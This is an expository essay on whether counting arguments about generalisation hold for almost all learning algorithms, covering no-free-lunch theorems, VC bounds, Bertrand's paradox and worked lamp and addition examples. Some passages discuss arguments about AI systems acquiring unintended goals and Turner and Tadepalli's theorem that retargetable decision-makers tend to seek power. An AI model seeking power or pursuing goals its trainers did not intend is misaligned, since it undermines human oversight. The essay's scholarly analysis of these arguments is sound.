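# Do counting arguments about generalisation hold for almost all learning algorithms?

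## What the claim says and what "almost all" could mean

In machine learning, a program learns a rule from examples. The rule generalises if it also works on cases that were not among the examples. A rule that fits its examples but fails on new cases overfits. A counting argument is an inference from "there are many more Xs than Ys" to "the outcome will probably be an X". Most of the rules that fit a set of examples fail on new cases, and the counting argument about generalisation is that a learner will therefore probably end up with one of those.

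Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, set out the argument in four steps for neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on many adjustable values called parameters. A network that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs outside its training data. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit than generalise, so, other things equal, training should produce one that overfits. Training here means stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for changing the parameters in small steps to reduce the error on the training data.

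The two authors wrote the argument as a parody and don't believe its conclusion. They wanted to discredit a parallel argument by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith about the goals that training might give to AI systems. They argue that if the same form of reasoning leads to a plainly false conclusion about overfitting, nobody should trust it about goals.

Belrose and Pope's illustration uses a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers, from a 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible input-output tables is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The training set had 992 problems, and requiring a table to agree with all of them shortens that number by only about four thousand digits. The share of the remaining tables that get more than half of the other problems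 right is so small that their software rounded it to zero, yet networks trained on the task do generalise.

That result rules out gradient descent picking at random among the functions that fit the training data, but it leaves open whether gradient descent is typical of learning algorithms. Someone could accept everything about trained networks and still hold that the counting argument is right about learning algorithms in general, and that the methods in use are exceptions that people worked hard to find. To assess that position, we need to know what is being counted.

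### A lamp with three switches

Suppose three switches, each on or off, control a lamp. The wiring determines which of the eight possible settings light the lamp, and this rule is the target function. Say the lamp lights when at least two switches are on. Somebody who cannot see the wiring tries two settings and finds that the lamp stays dark with every switch off and lights with every switch on. These two labelled settings are the training set.

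A hypothesis is a candidate rule for the lamp. A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a training set and returns a hypothesis, and it is interpolating if the hypothesis agrees with every training example. Six settings remain untried, and the lamp could be on or off in each, so 2⁶ = 64 hypotheses fit the two examples. One of them is the true rule. Another is "the lamp lights when an odd number of switches is on", which is wrong on all six untried settings. "The lamp lights when the first switch is on" also fits the examples, and is right on four of the six.

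The score in that last sentence is off-training accuracy, the share of inputs absent from the training set that a hypothesis labels correctly. Training inputs are deliberately left out. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), this keeps the score from reflecting the ability to reproduce the training set, which is usually of no interest and could mislead. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that most of learning theory scores a hypothesis over all inputs, including those in the training set. The two scores are nearly equal when there are so many inputs that repeats are rare, but not when there are only eight switch settings.

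Nothing in the two examples favours "at least two" over "an odd number". If an algorithm returns "at least two", it does so because of its inductive bias, which is whatever besides the data makes a learner prefer some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that learners need such a bias because deductive logic forces no relation between seen and unseen data. Preferring the simpler rule does not obviously decide the lamp example, since both rules take about half a line to write down.

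### Targets, hypotheses and algorithms

The counting argument can mean at least three things, and they are easy to confuse because the lamp gives the same fraction for each.

One claim is about targets, and says that a fixed learning algorithm fails on almost all target functions. For example, suppose an algorithm returns "at least two" after seeing these two examples. There are 64 ways to wire the lamp that would have produced the same two labels, and the algorithm returns the same rule for all of them, so its success depends entirely on which wiring the lamp actually has.

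| Untried settings labelled correctly | Number of wirings |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 |
| 5 of 6 | 6 |
| 4 of 6 | 15 |
| 3 of 6 | 20 |
| 2 of 6 | 15 |
| 1 of 6 | 6 |
| 0 of 6 | 1 |

The average is one half, as it would be for any other algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with the same eight inputs and six known labels. The two unknown labels leave four possible targets, and whatever the algorithm predicts for them is entirely right for one target, half right for two and entirely wrong for one. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this arithmetic.

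Whether a target defeats an algorithm depends on the pass mark. If five out of six counts as a pass, the algorithm passes on 7 of the 64 wirings, or 11%, and the other 89% is not "almost all". The phrase fits only as the number of untried inputs grows. With 30 untried inputs and the same pass mark, 25 correct, the algorithm passes on roughly one target in 6,000. Accuracy clusters around one half, so an algorithm that fails usually does about as well as a coin toss.

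A different claim is that, for a fixed target, almost all hypotheses that fit the training data are wrong. Here the wiring stays fixed and the candidate rule varies. The table still applies, with "hypotheses" in place of "wirings", but the count doesn't involve a learning algorithm. The first three steps of Belrose and Pope's parody amount to this claim. The fourth step, about what training will produce, needs the further assumption that training picks uniformly at random from the fitting hypotheses. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a statistician who does pick this way, then checks the result on a holdout set, meaning labelled examples kept out of training. The check rejects the hypothesis with overwhelming probability. If the statistician keeps drawing until a hypothesis passes, that hypothesis still does no better than chance outside the training and holdout sets.

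The claim that matters most here is that, for a fixed target, almost all learning algorithms fail, so the things being counted are now algorithms. The two tried settings could have shown any of four pairs of labels, and an interpolating algorithm must assign one of 64 hypotheses to each pair. That makes 64⁴, or 16,777,216, interpolating algorithms for this one pair of settings, not counting randomised ones. On the labels that the lamp actually gave, 262,144 of them, again one in 64, return the true rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a smaller example, in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories but 128 possible prediction algorithms.

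The fractions agree for the lamp because every algorithm got the same weight. If half of the total weight instead went to algorithms that return "at least two" for these labels, half of all algorithms, by weight, would succeed on the lamp. But 63 of the 64 fitting hypotheses would still be wrong, and each of the favoured algorithms would still fail on most other wirings. The claims about targets and hypotheses can therefore both be true while the claim about algorithms is false.

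Montañez (2016), in *The Famine of Forte*, treats two of these questions separately and proves a bound for each. Let p be the share of possible answers that count as a success, and q the required probability of success. At most p/q of all problems are favourable for a fixed algorithm, and at most p/q of all "strategies" are favourable for a fixed problem. If success on the lamp means finding one of the 7 hypotheses with five or six correct answers, and the required probability is 90%, the bound is (7/64)/0.9, or about 12%. Montañez defines a strategy as a probability distribution over answers, obtained by averaging over everything an algorithm might do on the problem. Many different algorithms can produce the same strategy, so his result for a fixed problem is about distributions of outputs, and it comes close to the claim about algorithms but does not prove it.

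### Almost all, by what measure?

Mathematicians use "almost all" to mean "all but a negligible part", and what counts as negligible varies. For a finite collection that grows, it can mean a share that tends to one. For example, the share of targets on which a fixed algorithm fails tends to one as the number of untried inputs grows. For an infinite collection with a probability distribution, it can mean probability one. A number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability one, although there are infinitely many fractions in that range. "Almost all" can also mean all but finitely many. Almost all prime numbers are odd in this sense, since 2 is the only exception.

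To speak of shares or probabilities, we need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size or probability to sets of functions, algorithms or parameter settings. For the 64 lamp hypotheses, the obvious choice is the uniform count, which gives each hypothesis the same weight, and one can make this choice without noticing.

Infinite collections make the choice harder to miss. Belrose and Pope recall an example from the 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*: infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass exactly through a given set of data points, and "almost all" of them are terrible away from those points. Bare counting cannot establish that. Take a polynomial that fits the points x₁ to xₙ and also predicts well nearby, and add to it

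c · (x − x₁)(x − x₂) … (x − xₙ).

The added term is zero at every data point, so the sum fits the data perfectly whatever the value of c. A tiny c barely changes the predictions nearby, while a huge c ruins them. There are infinitely many values of each sort, and no probability distribution is uniform over the whole number line, so there is no fact about what "almost all" of these polynomials do until somebody specifies how c arises. The textbook is right if c comes from a very wide range and wrong if it comes from a narrow band around zero.

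"Almost all" can make sense without a measure. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, studied methods that predict an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, and he compared their successes with their failures without using probabilities. If a method must be right on every digit from some point on, it succeeds on a countable set of sequences (one that fits in a numbered list) and fails on an uncountable set, which is larger in set theory's sense. If errors may continue so long as they become ever rarer, the successes and failures are equally numerous, but the successes still form a topologically small, or "meagre", set, roughly one built from a list of sets that are each full of holes. When Belot allows only computable methods and computable sequences, successes and failures count as equally large by both set size and ordinary topology, and he needs a notion that combines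 topology with computability to make failure the common case again.

These results are sound, but they do little to show what training will probably produce. They hold the method fixed and vary the sequence, so they belong with the claim about targets. A meagre set can also have probability one, so something rare in Belot's sense is not necessarily unlikely. And in a finite collection, such as the parameter settings that a given computer can store, comparing sizes of infinity cannot distinguish between subsets, because all of them are finite.

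Montañez writes that his proportion of favourable problems stays small whichever distribution over problems holds in the real world. This is true, but the proportion is itself a uniform count, so it doesn't avoid the problem. If most problems that arise in the real world are among the favourable few, an algorithm can succeed nearly every time even though the proportion is tiny. Montañez accepts this when he says that the true distribution must favour problems that suit an algorithm for it to gain on average.

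### New inputs and inputs of a new kind

Off-training accuracy treats all unseen inputs alike, but in practice they differ. Suppose the person at the lamp sets each switch by tossing a coin. The next setting may well be untried, but it comes from the same process as the earlier ones, so it is a new input from the training distribution. Now suppose the third switch was taped down throughout the trials and somebody then removes the tape. Any setting with that switch up is outside the training distribution.

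The counting argument does not distinguish between new inputs from the training distribution and inputs of a new kind, because it treats every untried setting as equally open. Real learners can behave very differently in the two situations. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which performance in training was an excellent guide to test performance, even on test sets that looked fairly different. A contrary case comes up in the comments on their essay. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge, and the agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Further levels of the same design would never have exposed the difference. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this behaviour. A learner can therefore be accurate on new inputs from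 the training distribution and still fail on inputs of a new kind, so evidence about one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

With these distinctions in hand, the claim can take a form that evidence could count against. Fix a target function f of the sort that people want to learn, a distribution of inputs, and a training set S that f has labelled. Choose a measure μ on interpolating learning algorithms, and choose it without looking at f, since anyone who may look can load the weights to get either answer. Draw an algorithm A from μ, run it on S, and score the resulting hypothesis on unseen inputs from the same distribution. The claim is that, for any margin ε above zero,

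μ{A : off-training accuracy of A(S) ≥ chance + ε} → 0

as the number of unseen inputs grows with S held fixed. "Chance" is one half for a lamp and 1/k where there are k possible labels. Everything in the expression is now definite except μ, and the dispute is over whether any μ that people have a reason to adopt makes the statement true.

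## What a uniform count proves about functions and about learning algorithms

The simplest choice of μ gives every learning algorithm the same weight. The claim is then true, and it has a short proof that builds on the no-free-lunch theorem. That theorem is about targets, though people sometimes cite it as a result about most algorithms. Counting over algorithms instead takes a separate argument.

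### How the fitting functions split

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training set gives the correct labels of m inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the training set and that, for any unseen input and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give the input that label.

The proof is a count of the functions that fit the data. These functions all have the same labels on the m observed inputs. On each of the other n − m inputs, a function can independently take any of k labels, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 free choices, and therefore kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions, whichever label is chosen.

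An algorithm given only the training set cannot distinguish between the kⁿ⁻ᵐ targets that agree with that set. Any label it predicts for an unseen input is correct for one in k of those targets, so its accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged uniformly over the targets, is 1/k. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and it holds for every algorithm, including those that fit their training data badly.

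Ebtekar and colleagues work an example with n = k = 19. The inputs and labels are the numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around, so that 19 counts as 0. Three observations are available: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Where does 0 go? Most people would say 0, on the theory that the rule is f₁(x) = x. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the observations, about 288 quintillion, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers. One of the rivals is

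f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

which sends 0 to 9. The product in f₂ is zero at the three observed inputs and, because 19 is prime, nowhere else. So f₁ and f₂ disagree on all 16 unseen inputs, and a learner that returns one when the other is true gets every one of them wrong.

If f₁ is the true rule, the fitting functions get fewer than one of the 16 unseen inputs right on average (16/19, or about 0.84). Only about one in 40 million gets more than half right.

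If we allow only polynomials of degree three or less, there are 130,321 functions in this arithmetic, and 19 of them fit the observations. They have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c running from 0 to 18. At any unseen input the 19 values of c give 19 different labels, so the split is as even as before and the average accuracy is still 1/19. However, one candidate is right at every unseen input and the other 18 are wrong at all of them. A random pick from these 19 is therefore the true rule one time in 19, compared with one time in 288 quintillion for a random pick from all fitting functions. The even split at each input fixes the average score, but the chance of a very good score also depends on how the labels at different inputs are related.

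### Wolpert, Schaffer and the uniform average

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, David Wolpert published an early version of the theorem in 1992, and Schaffer followed in 1994 with what he called a conservation law for generalisation performance. Wolpert used the phrase "no free lunch" in papers of 1995 and 1996 and credited it to the computer scientist D. Haussler. The underlying observation is much older. George Boole pointed out in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws should not change what we expect of future ones.

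Wolpert and Schaffer proved more general results than the simple count above. Their versions allow noisy labels and any distribution of inputs, provided that the average over ways of labelling the inputs is uniform. With two labels, the average accuracy on unseen inputs must be one half because, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, every situation in which a classifier does well on those inputs has an inverse in which it does badly. Flipping all the unseen labels turns an accuracy of 80% into 20%. Each pair of situations averages to one half if both are treated as equally likely.

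Cross-validation tests several learning methods on examples held back from training and keeps the method that does best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert compares it with a perverse version that keeps the method that does worst. The two do equally well on unseen inputs when their results are averaged uniformly over targets. Wolpert argues that nobody has formal grounds for preferring ordinary cross-validation to the perverse version without some assumption about targets. He grants that it is hard to imagine a scientist choosing the perverse version, and he uses the uniform distribution as a tool for working out what other distributions imply, not as a description of the world.

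### Four-digit addition by hand

The addition network from the previous section shows how lopsided these counts become when there are many inputs and labels. Among tables that fit the training data, the share with more than 50% off-training accuracy was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to handle, but simple arithmetic gives an upper bound.

Of the 100,000,000 pairs of numbers, 992 are training problems and 99,999,008 are unseen. A table that gets more than half of the unseen problems right must be right on every problem in some set of 49,999,504. At each unseen problem, one fitting table in 19,999 has the right answer, and the answers at different problems are independent. For any given set of 49,999,504 unseen problems, the share of fitting tables that are right on every problem is therefore 1/19,999 to the power of 49,999,504, or about 10 to the power of −215.0 million.

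Many different sets would do, but there are fewer than 2 to the power of 99,999,008 of them, a number with about 30.1 million digits. Every table above 50% is right on at least one of these sets, so multiplying the share by the number of sets gives an upper bound:

share above 50% ≤ 2^99,999,008 × (1/19,999)^49,999,504 ≈ 10^(−184.9 million).

A much lower pass mark would make little difference. The average fitting table gets about 5,000 of the unseen problems right, or one in 19,999. Fewer than one in 10^1,800,000 fitting tables get even 1% right.

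All of these figures count tables, each of which takes about 179 megabytes to specify, according to Belrose and Pope. The figures describe what would happen if training picked uniformly from all fitting tables, and they don't measure how many of a network's parameter settings produce each table.

### Counting algorithms for a fixed target

We now fix the target f and the training set S, and let the algorithm vary. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, treats a learning method as a function that maps every possible training set to a hypothesis. A deterministic algorithm, one that uses no random numbers, is then equivalent to a list that pairs each possible training set with the hypothesis the algorithm returns for it. If there are T possible training sets and kⁿ possible hypotheses for each, there are (kⁿ)ᵀ such lists.

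Only the line for S affects how the algorithm does on S. For any hypothesis h, exactly (kⁿ)ᵀ⁻¹ lists have h on that line, because each of the other T − 1 lines can hold any hypothesis. This number is the same for every h, so an algorithm drawn uniformly at random and run on S is equally likely to output each of the kⁿ hypotheses.

When all hypotheses are equally likely, the labels at different inputs are independent, and each is right with probability 1/k. The number of correct labels among the n − m unseen inputs therefore has a binomial distribution, the kind that also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, gives for any d above zero

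share of algorithms with off-training accuracy of at least 1/k + d ≤ exp(−2d²(n − m)).

The right-hand side goes to zero as the number of unseen inputs grows. So under the uniform count, almost all deterministic learning algorithms fail to beat chance by any fixed margin. Montañez proved his bound for distributions over answers, whereas this argument is about the algorithms themselves. It requires only that each line of the list can be filled in separately.

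The result still holds if we exclude the many algorithms that don't fit their training data. In the list for an interpolating algorithm, each line must hold a hypothesis that agrees with that line's training set, so the line for S has kⁿ⁻ᵐ permitted entries. The lines are still independent, so these entries are equally likely, and together they contain every combination of labels on the unseen inputs exactly once. The number of correct labels therefore has the same binomial distribution as before.

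With two labels and 100 unseen inputs, about 2.8% of algorithms reach 60% off-training accuracy. With 1,000 unseen inputs, the share falls to roughly one in seven billion (Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about two in a billion). The addition figure also applies to algorithms. Among interpolating algorithms that receive the 992 training problems, the share that would get more than half of the remaining sums right is below 10 to the power of −184.9 million.

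The breakfast example shows how this differs from the no-free-lunch theorem. The results fit in a grid with a row for each of the 128 prediction algorithms and a column for each of the 8 possible histories, where each cell gives the number of mornings the algorithm predicts correctly. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald show, every row has the same mix of scores: one history with three correct predictions, three with two, three with one and one with none. This sameness across rows is the no-free-lunch theorem. Every column also has the same mix: for any history, 16 algorithms are right on all three mornings, 48 on two, 48 on one and 16 on none.

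The pattern in the rows does not guarantee the pattern in the columns. Suppose we delete every row except the one for the algorithm that always predicts a tasty breakfast. That row still obeys the no-free-lunch theorem, but the columns now differ, with a perfect score for three tasty breakfasts and zero for three bad ones. The columns match in the full grid because it contains every algorithm once. Citing Wolpert's theorem therefore does not settle the question about algorithms, even though the uniform count gives the same answer for functions and algorithms.

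The bound also weights all unseen inputs equally. If some come up more often than others, and wₓ is input x's share of future unseen cases, the bound becomes exp(−2d²/Σwₓ²). This is weak when a few inputs account for most cases, so the claim requires future cases to be spread over many inputs. For example, if a single unseen input accounts for half of the future cases, one algorithm in k gets that input right and so scores at least 50%, however many other inputs exist.

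### Does it matter that real targets have structure?

The usual response to the no-free-lunch theorem is that the world is not uniformly random. Sutherland (2025) gives this response in the university lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, and adds that we know from experience which kinds of hypotheses tend to work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues for a sharper version of the response. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, then the next label is a coin toss however many examples one has seen. Averaging uniformly over targets thus amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible, which is why all algorithms do equally badly there.

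This is a good answer to the theorem about targets, but a non-uniform distribution isn't enough by itself. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) describes non-uniform distributions under which the choice of algorithm still makes no difference to the expected loss. Even when the choice does matter, the distribution might favour the wrong algorithm, so a learner needs one that favours the targets it is suited to. The same paper gives an example in which an idealised classifier does well on sufficiently simple targets, even with modest amounts of data, provided the training inputs are varied enough.

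Wolpert replied in 1996 that as many distributions over targets favour algorithm A over algorithm B as the reverse, so anyone who claims that the real distribution favours A has to show it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weights every distribution equally, which makes the same unargued assumption about distributions that the uniform count makes about targets. They are right that Wolpert needs to justify his weighting.

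Regularities in nature don't refute the result about algorithms, because that result holds for each target separately. The target can be as structured as one likes, such as addition or "the lamp is always on". The proof uses the target f only to determine the correct label at each unseen input, and a randomly drawn hypothesis assigns that label with probability 1/k, whichever label it is.

A formula of Wolpert's, from *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the symmetry plain. In simplified form it is

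expected accuracy = Σ P(f | S) · P(h | S) · a(f, h),

where the sum runs over all targets f and hypotheses h. P(f | S) is the probability of each target given the training set, and it depends only on the world. P(h | S) is the probability that the algorithm returns h, and a(f, h) is the off-training accuracy of h when f is true. If P(f | S) is uniform over the fitting functions, the sum comes to 1/k whatever the algorithm. If P(h | S) is uniform, as it is for a randomly drawn algorithm, the sum comes to 1/k whatever the world. Structure in nature makes P(f | S) uneven and does nothing to P(h | S).

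Unlike the result about algorithms, the no-free-lunch theorem about targets still has some content without the uniform weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend a weaker version of the theorem that needs no weighting: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. The corresponding statement about algorithms is trivial, because for any target, one algorithm always returns that target and another always returns a function that is wrong everywhere.

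The uniform count treats the hypotheses an algorithm returns for different training sets as independent, so a typical algorithm returns unrelated hypotheses for two training sets that differ in a single label. If it is given one more example, its new predictions on all the remaining inputs are unrelated to its old ones. Few people would call this learning, so how interesting the result is depends on the reasons for giving such algorithms the same weight as the rest.

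### Repeated inputs and chosen hypothesis classes

Both theorems concern inputs outside the training set. If there are two labels, no noise, and 90% of future inputs already appeared in training, then every interpolating algorithm labels that 90% correctly. A typical one also gets about half of the new inputs right, so it scores about 95% overall.

Learning theory also has positive results for new inputs, but they are relative to a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the class contains a million rules and at least one of them fits 400 examples drawn independently from some distribution. A rule that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs fits all 400 examples with probability at most 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.2 in a billion. With a million rules, the chance that any such rule fits them all is at most about 0.12%. So with high probability, every rule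 in the class that fits the examples is at least 95% accurate on further draws from the same distribution, and every interpolating algorithm that picks from the class succeeds.

Here a count over algorithms gives the opposite answer from the uniform count, because it includes only algorithms that use a small, suitable class. The guarantee extends to classes without a perfect rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the fewest training errors. For a finite class F and m independent examples, the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most √(ln|F| / (2m)). With a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points.

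For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the number of rules. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of two labels. Sterkenburg sets out the central theorem that a class has a guarantee that holds for every distribution of data if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sutherland uses a uniform count to prove a matching limit. The proof starts with 2m inputs on which the class can produce every labelling. One labelling is chosen at random, and a learner sees m examples. A new input drawn from the 2m is unseen at least half the time, and the learner then has a one-half chance of mislabelling it, so the average error is at least one quarter. At least one labelling must give an error as high as the average, so for every learner there is a target in the class on which it does badly from m examples.

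These guarantees do not determine which class to choose. In the example with 19 inputs, the straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of 361 functions, and so do the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class contains exactly one function that fits the three observations, f₁ for the lines and f₂ for the cubics. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that the two classes have the same formal status, and that the impression that the second is rigged comes from us. Sutherland extends the point to any class of rules with two labels. Flipping every rule's output on the same arbitrary set of inputs produces a new class with the same VC dimension, and thus the same guarantee, but the new class may be useless for the targets that suited the original.

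Choosing the class at random does not work either. If a million rules are drawn uniformly from all two-label functions, the chance that even one of them fits 400 distinct training inputs is below 10 to the power of −114. The class will almost certainly underfit, doing badly even on the training data. Ebtekar and colleagues say that one can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but apparently not both.

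Wolpert also objects that such guarantees average over the training sets one might have drawn, whereas a learner has only one. The guarantees can still be correct. Suppose the target is uniformly random. Then a class of a million rules almost never contains one that fits 400 examples. If one does fit, it fits by luck, and its expected accuracy off the training set is still one half. The guarantee limits how often such luck occurs, but working out how likely luck is once a rule has fitted requires an assumption about the target. Sterkenburg accepts a similar caution about reading the guarantees as verdicts on the particular hypothesis a learner has selected.

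Sterkenburg also concedes that the theory seems ill-equipped to explain how deep neural networks generalise. If a network can produce every labelling of its training inputs, its class has a VC dimension at least as large as the training set, so the standard guarantee gives no useful bound on its error. If such a network does well on new inputs, the explanation has to involve which of the many fitting functions its training tends to return.

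## Which measure on learning algorithms would make the claim true

The uniform count over algorithms makes the claim true, but few people would defend it as a description of how learning algorithms come about. Other measures also make the claim true. Suppose we fix a target and a training set S, draw an algorithm from a measure, and run it on S. Whether the measure makes the claim true depends only on the resulting distribution over the labels that the algorithm's hypothesis gives to the N unseen inputs.

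### Symmetry fixes the average, independence does the rest

Suppose this distribution stays the same when we permute the k labels on the unseen inputs and leave the training labels alone. Each label is then equally likely at each unseen input. The correct label has probability 1/k, so average off-training accuracy is 1/k whatever the target.

The symmetry that gives 1/k is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it changes the predictions but not the training data. With two labels, it pairs each algorithm with another that fits the same training data but gives the opposite answer on every new input, and it requires equal weight for both. Renaming the labels in the training data as well as the predictions does not force accuracy to 1/k. For example, an algorithm that always predicts the most common training label is unchanged by this renaming, and it is always right if the lamp is always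 on.

Even so, an average of 1/k does not show that the claim holds for almost all algorithms. A measure could put half its weight on algorithms that return the true lamp rule, "at least two", and half on algorithms that return "an odd number", which is wrong on all six untried settings. The average accuracy would be one half, yet half of the algorithms, by weight, would get everything right. The same is possible with a million untried inputs.

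The average accuracy alone limits the weight on accurate algorithms a little more when there are many labels. Accuracy cannot be negative, so if it averages 1/k with k labels, at most 1/(ka) of the weight can belong to algorithms with accuracy a or better. Four-digit addition has 19,999 possible answers, so at most about one ten-thousandth of the weight can belong to algorithms that reach 50%. With two labels and a threshold of 90%, the bound is 56%, which excludes very little.

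The missing ingredient is independence across unseen inputs. Let ρ be the correlation between being right at one unseen input and being right at another, averaged over all pairs. For a symmetric measure, the variance of off-training accuracy is

(1/k)(1 − 1/k) · [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

As N grows, this variance goes to zero exactly when ρ does. If the variance goes to zero, nearly all of the weight lies close to 1/k and the claim is true. Conversely, if the claim is true, almost no weight lies well above 1/k. Since the average is fixed at 1/k, almost none can lie well below it either, so the variance must go to zero. For a symmetric measure, then, the claim is true if and only if ρ goes to zero.

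The uniform count has ρ = 0, and the pair of opposite lamp rules has ρ = 1. A small correlation is enough to spoil the result. If 99% of the weight follows the uniform count and the other 1% is split evenly between a perfect learner and its opposite, ρ is 0.01, but the perfect learner keeps 0.5% of the weight however many inputs there are.

Independence is also an odd assumption about learners. It implies that a good holdout score is no evidence about the remaining inputs, as with the statistician who kept drawing hypotheses until one passed. With anything people would recognise as a learner, success on some unseen inputs is evidence about others. For example, a network that correctly adds two numbers it never saw in training will probably add two others correctly, since the same procedure produces both answers.

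### Counting within an orbit

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem that comes close to letting us say "most" without choosing a measure over everything. The theorem concerns decision procedures in general, and the paper's running example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple.

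The procedure takes a parameter θ. In the simplest case, θ is a list of three utilities, one for each ending, and the procedure picks the ending with the highest utility. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the endings. These six assignments form the orbit of θ, which is the set of all its permuted versions. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit has it in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same two-to-one ratio.

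The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. A procedure is retargetable from A to B with multiplicity n if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that turn every A-favouring version of θ into n B-favouring versions. The new versions must all be permitted inputs, and no two may coincide. Each A-favouring version therefore yields n B-favouring versions that it shares with no other, so within every orbit the B-favouring versions outnumber the A-favouring ones by at least n to one, which is what "most" means in the theorem.

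Counting within orbits has an advantage over a plain count because each orbit is finite, whereas there is no uniform distribution over all real-valued utilities. We can weight the orbits as unevenly as we like, for example by strongly preferring the numbers 10, 5 and 0 to all others. As long as the versions inside each orbit get equal weight, B is favoured at least n times as often as A. The procedure need not maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli include one that reads a dial with six positions and chooses A only at position 1, so B is favoured over A by five to one. But the theorem does not apply to a procedure that heads for the ghost whatever θ is, because that procedure is not retargetable.

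The theorem also applies to a learner that gives a different score to each of the 64 lamp hypotheses that fit the data and returns the one with the highest score. Seven hypotheses are right on at least five of the six untried settings, and 57 are not. Whenever one of the seven has the highest score, swapping the scores of all seven with those of seven failing hypotheses makes the learner fail. The 57 contain eight separate groups of seven, so in every orbit, score assignments that lead to failure outnumber those that lead to success by at least eight to one. This ratio grows without limit as the number of untried inputs grows, so the theorem supports "almost all" for learners of this kind.

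But giving equal weight to every member of an orbit has the same effect as counting hypotheses uniformly. If every rearrangement of the scores is equally likely, then each of the fitting hypotheses is equally likely to score highest among them and become the learner's output. A learner that scores hypotheses by their simplicity shares its orbit with learners that nearly all score them by no recognisable principle. The theorem doesn't justify weighting them equally.

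Turner later objected to using such results to predict what training will produce, and cited his own papers as examples of irrelevant counting arguments. He argued that showing most functions have some property does not show that training will find a function with it. A repaired argument would have to measure how many of a network's parameter settings lead to each outcome. His criticism does not dispute the mathematics, and it seems right. A network's training labels are a parameter that retargets the result, and most ways of shuffling the 992 correct sums among the 992 training problems would teach a network something other than addition. But nobody trains networks on shuffled sums, so we can't use that majority to predict what the networks people actually train will learn.

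### Indifferent to what?

People usually justify giving alternatives equal weight by the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour some over others. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues against this principle at length. Coins and dice are no evidence for it as a general rule, because people make them to land evenly. If we apply the principle to the angle at which a die comes to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on a corner. And if we divide the possibilities coarsely enough ("either it happens or it doesn't"), every event has a probability of 50%.

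Belrose and Pope also mention Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle with its corners on that circle.

| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circumference | With a corner of the triangle at the first point, the second falls on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
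| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there | The point is less than half a radius from the centre | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point in the disc and make it the chord's midpoint | The point falls inside a concentric circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

All three methods are uniform over something, and the question does not specify which method to use.

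The same thing happens with learning. One way to be indifferent about the lamp is to give each of the 64 fitting hypotheses equal weight. Another is to give equal weight to each possible number of untried settings that light the lamp, from zero to six, and then divide that weight equally among the hypotheses with that number. Suppose the true rule is that any switch lights the lamp, so all six untried settings light it. The hypotheses that get at least five of the six right have 7/64 (11%) of the total weight under the first method and 2/7 (29%) under the second.

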